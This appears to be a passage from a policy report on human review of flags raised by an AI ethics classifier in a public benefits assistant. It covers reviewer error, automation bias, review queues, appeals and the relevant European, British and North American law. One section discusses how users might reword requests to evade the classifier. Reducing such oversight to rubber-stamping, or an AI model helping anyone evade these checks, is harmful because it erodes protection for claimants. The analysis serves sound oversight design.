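The 240 daily flags take 12 hours to read at three minutes each, or 20 hours at the five minutes allowed earlier for a fuller review. Two officials who each read for 400 minutes a day can complete 266 quick reviews, only 26 more than the daily average. If a badly worded letter from the office caused 600 flags in one day, 334 would remain unread that evening, and the officials would need about 13 working days to catch up.

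If the false-positive rate rose to 5%, as in the earlier example, the 5,075 daily flags would take about 254 hours to review. That is work for 38 officials, who would find one violation in every 63 cases. Rather than hire them, the service should switch off the flags' effects and correct the threshold.

For smaller surges, the width of the band can depend on the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that fixed thresholds send reviewers too many cases at busy times and too few at quiet times, when idle reviewers could have prevented some of the system's mistakes. Under their rule, a case joins the queue only if the harm a review would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause other cases. The rule estimates this delay from the number of similar cases already waiting. In their simulations, it did substantially better than rules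 that ignore congestion.

Their model concerns posts on a platform, which keep doing harm until somebody removes them. A chat answer has done much of its harm by the time the user has read it, so a late review prevents less. The rule would also make a citizen's chance of a review depend on how many other people had written that day. This may be acceptable when a review only decides whether a log entry stays, but somebody waiting for a withheld answer should get a review on busy days too.

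A public body should decide before launch what happens to cases that nobody has time to read:

- The office sends no warning or report and restricts nobody's access until an official has read the case.
- A temporary restriction ends at a fixed time unless an official confirms it.
- A user whose answer is withheld gets a phone number or another way to reach a person, and goes ahead of cases where nobody is waiting.
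- A case that has waited too long leaves the queue with the note "not reviewed", and doesn't count against the user later.

These defaults mean that a staff shortage leads to more misses rather than more unjustified penalties. For a label such as harm to children, the misses may be too serious to accept, in which case the office needs reserve staff. Telling reviewers to read faster is the worst solution, because the record would still show that a person had examined each case. The office should also read a random sample of the cases that left the queue unread, to estimate how many misses the shortage causes.

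### Confident errors

A review band doesn't catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. In Laya's test, the calibrated model rated the severity of one security incident wrongly with a confidence of 1.0. Of the 177 security decisions it settled, it got 26 (14.7%) wrong. Widening the band doesn't help much with high-confidence errors, because a case with a confidence of 1.0 goes to a person only if every case does.

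The service therefore needs a random sample of the cases it settles automatically, both above and below the band. The standing sample of 100 messages a day described earlier provides the cases from below. At three minutes per message, reading it takes another five hours a day, which raises the total to 17 hours and the number of officials needed from two to three.

If the system also acts automatically on cases above the band, those cases need a separate sample, because they are too rare to appear often in a sample of all messages. A test that detects the difference between an error rate of 14% and a target of 10%, as in Laya's case, four times out of five needs about 400 cases. A service that read ten such cases a day would need 40 days. Until then, it should either keep the automatic action mild or have an official confirm every case.

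## How reliable human reviewers are

Officials uphold some false flags and overturn some correct ones, which the arithmetic for the review band left out. Suppose the officials in the running example uphold 95% of correct flags and 10% of false ones. Of the day's 240 flags, 80 are correct and 160 are false, so they uphold 76 correct flags and 16 false ones. Their review reduces the share of false flags from 67% of all flags to 17% of upheld ones.

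If the false-positive rate rose to 5%, the same officials would face 5,075 flags and uphold 76 correct ones and about 500 false ones. About 87% of the upheld flags would be wrong, even though an official had read every one. The odds that a flag is correct change in the same way whatever the queue looks like:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of correct flags upheld / share of false flags upheld)

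In this example, review by officials multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 9.5. That is enough when one flag in three is correct before review, because only about 17% of the flags they uphold are then wrong. When only one in 63 is correct, about 87% of upheld flags are wrong. To get back to 17%, officials could uphold only about one false flag in 300, so review can't make up for a badly set threshold.

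The figures of 95% and 10% may be generous. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check real Los Angeles court cases against debtors who had not responded. Half of the students also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the case file. In 11 of the 204 reviews in each group, the case had a defect that should have ruled out a judgment against the debtor. Students working alone caught eight of the 11, and those with the assistant caught nine. The table applies both groups' error rates to the example.

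| Reviewer | Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | Wrong share of upheld flags, 240 a day | Wrong share, 5,075 a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official in the example | 95% | 10% | 17% | 87% |
| Law student alone | 73% | 18% | 33% | 94% |
| Law student with AI assistant | 82% | 9% | 18% | 87% |

Debt files are not chat messages and 11 defects are few, so these rates are only a rough guide.

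Reviewers' errors matter most for severe actions. If officials made no errors, reviewing all 240 flags before restricting anyone's access would clearly be worthwhile. But real officials uphold 16 false flags along with 76 correct ones. If a wrongful restriction is fifty times as bad as a miss, those 16 do as much harm as 800 misses, while the correct ones prevent at most 76 misses. The office would do less harm by restricting nobody. Review is worthwhile here only if officials uphold no more than about one false flag in 150, so they need a much stricter standard of proof for a restriction than for a log entry.

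### Deference and selective trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. If the officials in the example upheld a quarter of the flags without reading them and judged the rest as before, they would uphold 52 false flags a day instead of 16.

People often accept an AI model's suggestions even when the model has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Those who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. A review band likewise sends officials the cases on which a classifier has low confidence.

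Deferring to a computer can be sensible if it is usually right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions on their own and then saw two answers from AI systems. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI answers, and even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. But their accuracy rose from just over a third on their first answers to 81.7% on their final ones. An official has much less reason to defer to the classifier in the example, because two out of three of its flags are wrong.

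In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice from AI. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Some of the professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

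The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed both AIs only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. Officials can therefore override a tool often and still make decisions that reflect its bias.

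The evidence is weaker for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In Dutch experiments, people judged teachers using predictions of the teachers' performance. They showed no general automation bias, but followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A repeat with civil servants, soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, didn't find this pattern.

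A public body should still check for it, because it would make unequal flagging worse. In the earlier breakdown by language, people writing in a second language sent 5% of the messages and received 50 of the 160 false flags. If officials upheld 20% of those 50 and 10% of the other 110, these users would receive nearly half of the wrongly upheld flags.

### Rare violations

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, miss a target more often when it is rare. Violations are rare in the standing sample of 100 messages a day, where readers come across one about every ten days, but not in the example's normal review queue, where one flag in three is correct.

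If readers overlook violations in that sample, the classifier looks better than it is. It misses 20 violations a day, but if readers overlook half of those in the sample, the service will estimate that it misses only ten and that its recall is 89% instead of 80%.

Routine review can fail badly, as it did at the court in Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues drew a random sample of 92 cases in which a debt buyer had asked for a default judgment. The court granted all 92 requests, although six cases had a defect that should have ruled out a default judgment. Its staff spend about four minutes on each case and have over a dozen requirements to check.

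The students also did worst on the rarest type of defect they encountered. Without the AI assistant, they found 91% of problems with the date of the last payment, which affected 32 of the 204 reviews. They found only three of the six gaps in the debt's chain of ownership, and the assistant didn't raise that number. To find those three, they rejected about 25 cases for ownership gaps, or 14 with the assistant. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, since tracing ownership takes more reasoning than finding a date.

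### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that an official checks it, then blame the official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

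The queue of 5,075 flags illustrates Green's concern. The office could truthfully tell every affected user that an official had confirmed the flag, even though seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and Green concedes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did something similar. But the article also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of the algorithm. It argues that the law should require tests of oversight. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where they have proved effective in the case at hand. Both Walter and the article dispute how general Green's evidence is, but accept that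 oversight must be shown to work.

Andrews (2022) points out in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that human reviewers often lack training and resources and work under time pressure. Andrews would keep human review but add other safeguards, such as monitoring decisions for accuracy and recording the legal basis of each one.

The experiments show that people can oversee algorithms at least some of the time. The students in Worledge and colleagues' study caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and with its help they were more accurate and about a quarter faster. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the factual accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini models wrote for users. On the 280 sentences where an AI checker's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

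Gaudeul and colleagues' results support Green, and the task probably explains much of the difference. The students could compare each recommendation with the case file, and Jain and colleagues' participants could search the web. The recruiters and bankers saw only a grade and a few personal characteristics, and had no source that could prove the grade wrong. Ethics labelling involves both kinds of task. An official can see whether a message contains someone's identification number, but usually can't tell from the message whether an age limit is discriminatory. Human review is therefore more likely to work for the privacy label than for the discrimination label, and a public body should test it separately for each.

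None of these experiments tested the other half of Green's argument, that oversight rules protect agencies from blame, because it concerns how institutions behave. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a reason to take that claim seriously. It concludes that expert testimony currently seems to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision or that an oversight scheme is prone to it. Few benefit claimants can afford an expert. An office could make up for this by publishing how often its officials overturn flags and how well they do on test cases.

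### What the official sees

The most detailed evidence on how to present a case comes from experiments by Jain and colleagues, who divided participants into ten groups of about 72 and gave nine of the groups different kinds of help from the AI checker. The results below are for the sentences the AI was unsure about.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
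|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing a verdict with a confidence figure but no evidence also made people's judgments significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Only the quoted evidence improved their judgments when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. For an ethics flag, the closest equivalent is to show the message, the label's definition and the relevant passage, without the score.

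The best display may change as staff gain experience. In a later round, the participants' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence now reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

Some services may want to show the score only after the official has made a first judgement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this order reduced over-reliance, but the participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* also answered first and still usually gave up their own answer. A service that uses this order should save both judgements. If officials often change a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the score, the service should stop showing it. In the example, hiding the score would lose nothing, because all 240 flags have the same probability of about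 0.33.

Reviewers who can't see a message's score still know it was flagged. To hide that too, the service can mix flagged and unflagged messages, as in the shadow run, by adding the 100 messages from the standing sample to the queue. The mixed queue would have 340 messages, about a quarter of them violations.

Officials also need to see enough of the conversation to understand the message. "We reject all candidates over 50" looks like a violation until the official reads the previous message and sees that the user is quoting an employer's letter. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their strength was assessing an applicant's specific situation, and an official can't judge a situation from a single sentence. To limit the intrusion on the user's privacy, the software could show only the messages just before and after, and open the rest if the official gives a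 reason.

Breaking the decision into smaller questions may help too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a problem without seeing the model's answer didn't show the same over-reliance. Worledge and colleagues suspect their checklist of requirements made even the unaided students more accurate. For the discrimination label, an official might first decide whether the message describes unequal treatment, then whether the user is carrying it out or complaining about it, and finally whether the label applies.

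### Second readers and agreement

Two officials can read each flag separately, with a third to decide when they disagree. If all three have the error rates in the example and make their mistakes independently, they uphold about 79 correct flags a day and four or five false ones. This takes about 516 readings a day instead of 240, with two for each flag and a third for the 36 or so on which the first two disagree.

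Real reviewers tend to misjudge the same cases. In a follow-up by Jain and colleagues, participants with quoted evidence were right about the uncertain sentences 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. A majority vote of five people with the same individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. If eight of the 16 wrongly upheld flags in the example are messages that almost any official would misread, extra reviewers won't correct those eight.

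An office can reserve second readings for the cases where they matter most. Before imposing a restriction, it could require three officials to agree, each reading only the flags that the previous ones had upheld. If their errors were independent, two officials would uphold one false flag in 100, which exceeds the limit of one in 150, while three would uphold one in 1,000.

Review systems can also predict which cases people will disagree about. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for online communities, where a single moderator usually decides a case even though moderators often disagree. The system uses a model trained on past decisions to identify likely disagreements, and sends those cases to a panel. In a think-aloud study using real cases, it helped moderators resolve difficult cases more confidently, though this doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

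Agreement between reviewers is easy to measure and easy to misread. Suppose two officials each mark one message in a thousand as a violation. Even if they never mark the same one, they agree on 99.8% of messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Worledge and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time on one of the debt requirements, but kappa was only 0.50. They rejected so few cases that they would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. For two other requirements, they never rejected a case, so their agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined.

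Two officials who uphold every flag also agree perfectly, even though 160 of their 240 decisions are wrong. Kappa measures consistency rather than correctness. It is most useful for finding labels whose definitions officials interpret differently.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

A service can measure how accurate its officials are by planting cases with known answers in the queue. The planted cases should include both false flags and real violations, look like ordinary messages, and have no consequences for users. Officials should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

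If an official receives five planted false flags a day, the service has 100 results after 20 working days. If the official upheld ten of the 100, the true rate is between about 5% and 18%. That is precise enough to detect somebody who upholds nearly every flag, but not to rank colleagues. To show that an official wrongly upholds at most one false flag in 150, the standard for restrictions, the official would have to review about 450 planted false flags without upholding any.

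Planting five violations a day in the standing sample would also give its reviewers something to find and show how many violations they miss. The service then has to exclude the planted cases when it estimates prevalence or recall.

Officials should receive the results. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said they lacked feedback on their own decisions and the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed as they work with it. For example, an official who knows that four out of five surveillance flags have been wrong has a reason to read the next one carefully.

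### Time, authority and strain

Worledge and colleagues' trained annotators took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a debt case, more than three times as long as the court's staff took. A chat message is much shorter than a 55-page file, but three minutes may be too little for a label that depends on context. If careful reading takes ten minutes, the example's 240 flags need six officials instead of two. The software should record the time spent on each case, because a series of ten-second approvals is a warning sign.

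Officials also need the authority to disagree with the classifier. The people Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. If an office expects its staff to uphold most flags, they probably will. The classifier's precision is a better guide to how many they should uphold. In the example, officials overturn 148 of 240 flags, or 62%. If they overturned only 5%, they would uphold at least 148 false flags.

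Officials who are free to overturn flags may also act on their own prejudices. They should give a short reason for each decision, whether they uphold or overturn the flag, and someone should compare the results across languages and user groups. If officials had to give a reason only when they overturned a flag, agreeing with the classifier would be easier.

Officials who review some labels, such as harm to children, will see disturbing material. The experiments here used debt files, job applicants and factual sentences, so they don't show how well people judge such material at the end of a long week. Sensible precautions include a daily limit, rotation between labels, access to counselling, and the right to pass a case to a colleague without explanation. However, rotation gives each official less practice with a label.

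### AI models as reviewers

A large language model could review flags faster and more cheaply than officials. Jain and colleagues' AI checker classified 87.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But it did worse than people on the sentences where its confidence was low. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when people with quoted evidence classified those sentences and the AI classified the rest.

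An AI reviewer could read ethics flags first and pass only the ones it upholds to officials. If it had the same error rates as the officials in the example, and its errors were independent of theirs, the officials would receive 92 flags a day instead of 240. They would uphold 72 correct flags and about two false ones. The AI would clear four correct flags a day without anyone noticing, so officials should read a sample of what it clears.

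The saving depends on whether the AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the classifier. For example, both may wrongly flag a claimant's complaint about an automated decision. If the reviewer upheld 60% of the false flags, officials would still receive 172 flags a day. The risk is greater when the two models were trained on related material. Qwen3-32B generated UNESCO's synthetic training texts, so a reviewer from the same model family may apply much the same definition of discrimination as the classifier.

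An AI reviewer may also struggle with the same cases as people. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults and six AI reasoning models chose which of two posts was more likely to break a content policy similar to X's. Difficult choices affected people and models in similar ways. Agreement between an AI reviewer and an official on a hard case is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

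A service can measure how much an AI reviewer's errors overlap with the classifier's by giving the reviewer a few hundred flags that careful human reviewers have already overturned. If the AI reviewer upholds many of them, it shares the classifier's errors. The service should run the same test on two or three models from different developers and repeat it whenever a version changes.

The AI's verdict can also sway the official who reads the case next, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments. A safer design has the model point out relevant passages, as Worledge and colleagues' assistant did, and hides its verdict until the official has decided. An AI reviewer can't satisfy UNESCO's condition that humans make the final decision, however accurate it is.

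## What a flagged user is owed

Data-protection law gives people some rights over any record about them, even a log entry that nobody acts on. They can ask the public body to show them the record and correct mistakes. Stronger rights, such as human review, usually apply only when the public body makes a decision that affects the person. It therefore has to work out which of its responses to a flag count as such decisions.

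The rules are easiest to compare on one hypothetical case. In three conversations over a month, a claimant tells a benefits office's assistant that a computer stopped her payments and that no official ever looked at the file. Each time, the classifier flags her message for "absence of human oversight", although she is complaining about the lack of oversight. After the third flag, the software blocks her from the assistant for 30 days.

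If false flags fell at random at the running example's rate, someone who sent 100 harmless messages would have about a one in 1,700 chance of getting three false flags. But if the classifier flags one in ten of this claimant's messages about her dispute, she has a 59% chance of being blocked within 30 such messages.

### When a flag becomes a decision

European law looks at the effect on the person, whatever the office calls its action.

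| Response to the flag | What the user may lose | Is it a decision about the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer, with a link to an official page | A few minutes | Usually not |
| Access blocked for 30 days | A convenience, or the only practical way to pursue a claim | Yes, if the user has no good alternative |
| Report to a caseworker | Payments, during an investigation | Possibly, if caseworkers rely heavily on such reports |
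| Report to the police | Privacy, and in the worst case liberty | Possibly, for the same reason |

Withholding an answer is a mild harm only if the linked page answers the question. If the page is long and the user's deadline is tonight, the refusal could make her miss her chance to appeal. A phone number next to the link reduces that risk.

How the block affects the claimant depends on what else she can use. She can manage without the assistant if it only explains rules and the phone line works. If the office also accepts documents through the assistant, the block may prevent her from proving her claim.

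A report can do the most harm, although the user notices nothing at first, because it passes a suspicion to somebody who can stop a payment or open an investigation. That person may not know how often unreviewed flags are wrong (two out of three in the running example).

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

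In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision if the score played a determining role in whether the lender granted the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

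The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the Court was interpreting Article 22 for the first time.

No official took part in the decision in the claimant's case, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously the block affects her. If the effect is significant, the article prohibits the block unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. A benefits office has no such contract with her, and consent is a weak basis because she can't take her claim to another office. The office would therefore need a law that permits automatic blocks.

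The Court also said that such a law must let the claimant reach a person, give her side and challenge the block. It must also require the office to use suitable statistical procedures and keep the risk of errors low. An office that had never tested its thresholds on its own traffic would find this hard to show.

Adding an official who confirms each block may not solve the problem. The judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle what happens when an official in the same office approves flags as a matter of routine. But an official who upholds nearly every flag gives the classifier much the same weight as the banks gave SCHUFA's score. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* (2026), a review of classifiers in public services, calls this "de facto automation". It recommends that auditors examine how often staff accept the system's output, how long they take, why they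 disagree and how appeals end.

A report to a caseworker resembles the SCHUFA case more closely, because one unit raises the suspicion and another acts on it. If caseworkers suspend payments after almost every report, a court could treat the report itself as the decision.

SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but a classifier supplier usually works on an office's instructions, and the office normally remains responsible. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide whatever the office needs to explain a flag.

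### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Automated decisions with significant effects are generally lawful if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

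Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a more permissive system that relies on safeguards instead of a general ban. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on guidance for these rules.

Under these rules, the office could block the claimant automatically if it gave her the four safeguards. However, messages to a benefits office often mention depression or a disability, and the old restriction still largely applies when a decision relies even partly on such health data. The office would then need her explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. Because a classifier processes the whole message, the office would have trouble showing that the health details did not affect the decision.

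The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change takes away a right for all decisions that don't use such sensitive data. The organisation also saw a risk that Parliament would miss the chance to improve the safeguards. Under the change, the claimant's protection against an automatic block could depend on whether she happened to mention her health.

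The Act doesn't define "meaningful" beyond requiring the decision-maker to consider how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. The test is stricter than the one for the intelligence services, whose decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A benefits official who could have overruled the flag but never opened the conversation would probably meet the intelligence services' test and fail the ordinary one.

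If an official really does decide, the Act's four safeguards no longer apply. However, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, explains that other data-protection and public-sector rules often still require human review and transparency. It describes adequate review as timely, meaningful and competent. An office would do well to offer the four safeguards in either case, because the claimant can't tell how carefully the official read her messages.

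### Which assistants the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this definition to several systems that resemble parts of a benefits assistant.

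| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for possible fraud or errors, after which a person investigates | High-risk |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about an individual application | High-risk |
| Gives a caseworker facts such as the applicant's age, which the caseworker must review | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Matches people with support services from anonymised data, without evaluating eligibility | Outside the category |

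By this logic, an assistant that only explains benefit rules to the public is probably not high-risk, and neither is a classifier that checks its conversations for ethical concerns. But if the office sends the flags to caseworkers as signs of fraud, the classifier comes close to the system in the first row of the table. The European Commission classes that system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The same reasoning might apply to a block that keeps the claimant from completing her application.

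Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty of those who run high-risk systems. Systems that profile people can never use the exemption for narrow tasks. The Commission had still not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

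Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop it. Under Article 26, the office that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make a decision about them. Article 27 also requires the office to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 86, people can demand an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them.

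None of this would help the claimant in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for this group of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A public authority that starts using a high-risk system before that date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly in the meantime. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so she probably cannot rely on it until those rules apply. She does have the right to know that she is talking to an AI system, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

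### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more preliminary steps than Article 22 does. Its 2023 text applies to any system that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The block would probably count as an administrative decision, and the flags could count as a related assessment even if an official made the final decision.

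A Canadian federal office would have to complete and publish an impact assessment, give notice that it automates part of the process, explain how and why it reached the decision, and tell the claimant how to challenge it. A 30-day block is short and reversible, which points to one of the lower impact levels. At the lowest level, a general explanation on a website can be enough. That would serve this claimant poorly, because a general text about misuse of the assistant wouldn't tell her which three messages led to the block.

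The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

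Because the three flags are the only basis for the block, the memorandum would cover it if it significantly affected the claimant. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also directed agencies to notify people harmed by a decision, but the newer list of minimum practices does not include this. Without notice, a claimant may think the website is broken and not know there is a decision to appeal. The current memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while states run most unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid offices.

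### Notice and reasons

The legal differences matter less if an office gives every restricted user the same four things: a notice, a reason specific to the case, a way to correct errors and an appeal. The notice has to reach the claimant outside the assistant, since she can no longer log in, and in the language in which she wrote. For the case above, it might read like this:

> On 3, 11 and 24 November, our software flagged three of your chat messages under the heading "absence of human oversight". The flagged sentence was "a computer stopped my payments and nobody looked at my file". A member of staff read the messages on 25 November and decided that they broke our terms of use because [reason]. You cannot use the chat until 25 December. You can still reach us by phone or at the counter, and this does not affect your claim. If you think we are wrong, you can tell us by either route. A different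 member of staff will reply within two working days.

If a user is flagged for complaining about a machine's decision, anyone who has to write down the reason would notice the mistake, because such a complaint breaks no rule. An office that must write a reason before it blocks somebody will find some of its errors before the user does. The reason should name the rule the user broke, since a phrase like "absence of human oversight" would confuse most people.

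UNESCO's classifier scores a whole message and doesn't show which sentence was responsible for the score. The software can find that sentence by removing one sentence at a time and rescoring the rest. If the full message scores 0.93 and scores 0.20 without the second sentence, that sentence was decisive. If two sentences are similar, removing only one may barely change the score, so the software should also try removing both.

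This test explains the classifier's behaviour but doesn't justify the block. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* similarly argues that common explanation tools can be useful but don't make a decision accountable by themselves. The official has to read the passage in context and give a reason for the block that would be valid even if the software had never flagged the passage.

Users are owed less when the action is milder. When an answer is withheld, a line on the screen can give the general reason, the link and a button for reporting a mistake. The UK Government (2025) accepts in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* that nobody can check a chatbot's replies in real time, but tells departments to let users report problems and prompt a human review. When a flag is only logged, messaging every affected user would mostly cause alarm. The privacy notice should mention these flags, and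 the office should include them when somebody asks for a copy of their data.

### Correction and appeal

The person who decides the appeal should not be the one who imposed the block and must have the power to lift it. This reviewer should read the conversation and the label's definition before seeing the first official's reason, because the experiments on reviewers showed that a verdict can sway the next reader.

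The deadline for answering an appeal has to be much shorter than the restriction. If an office takes 30 days to answer an appeal against a 30-day block, the answer comes too late to help the claimant. Two working days is a reasonable target, and the block should end automatically if the office misses it.

An office has enough staff time to do this. In the running example, officials uphold 92 flags a day. If a block requires three upheld flags, there can be at most about 30 blocks a day. If every blocked user appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, appeals would take ten hours a day, less than the 12 hours officials already spend on the first quick review. Few people appeal in practice, so the office could use the spare time to review every block a second time, whether or not the user asks.

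Lifting the block doesn't put everything right. If the appeal succeeds, the office should also:

- cancel the overturned flags, so that they no longer count towards a future block;
- answer the questions the claimant couldn't ask, and extend any deadline she missed because of the block;
- withdraw reports based on the flags and tell everyone who received them;
- look for other users whom the classifier flagged for the same wording.

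If the claimant's objection to the first flag succeeds, she has only two flags left and the block has no basis. All three of her messages make the same complaint, so the reviewer should check them together rather than make her appeal the same mistake three times.

The office should also tell the user which data-protection authority, ombudsman or court can hear a further complaint. It needs to keep a record of the classifier's version, the threshold, the score, the official's reason and the time spent on the review, because without them a court can't judge whether human involvement was meaningful.

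### Whether reasons help people evade the classifier

One objection to this much openness is that users who are told why they were flagged can learn to avoid the next flag. The objection has some merit for deliberate abuse, because a user who wants somebody's private address and learns which phrase triggered the refusal can reword the request until it passes.

An office can name the label and quote the flagged passage without disclosing the score or the threshold. A user trying to evade the filter already knows from the refusal that it reacted, and can easily try other wordings. The score would help that user far more, because it would show whether each new version was getting closer to the threshold. Quoting the passage reveals little, because the user wrote it.

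How much detail a reason should give also depends on the action. By the weights used earlier, a wrongful restriction is fifty times as bad as a miss, so a clear reason that helped one user end such a restriction before it did much harm would be worth almost 50 additional misses. For withheld answers, a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, so a short reason and a link are a better balance. An office can check this by giving full reasons to half of the users whose answers it withholds and short ones to the rest, then having staff read a sample of both groups' next messages.

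Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows the police to skip the four safeguards when this is necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The equivalent rule for other public bodies has no such exception. A benefits office that has reported a user to the police may have good grounds to delay a notice, but it should record those grounds and a date to review them.

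Companies also object that their method is a trade secret. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A bare formula isn't enough, but the company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm to them. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

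### Public records of the tool

A notice helps one user, while a public record lets journalists, advice centres and researchers see how the tool treats everyone. British central departments and some of their agencies have to publish such records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The UK Government encourages other public bodies to do the same but doesn't require it, so a local council could run the benefits assistant in the example without publishing a record.

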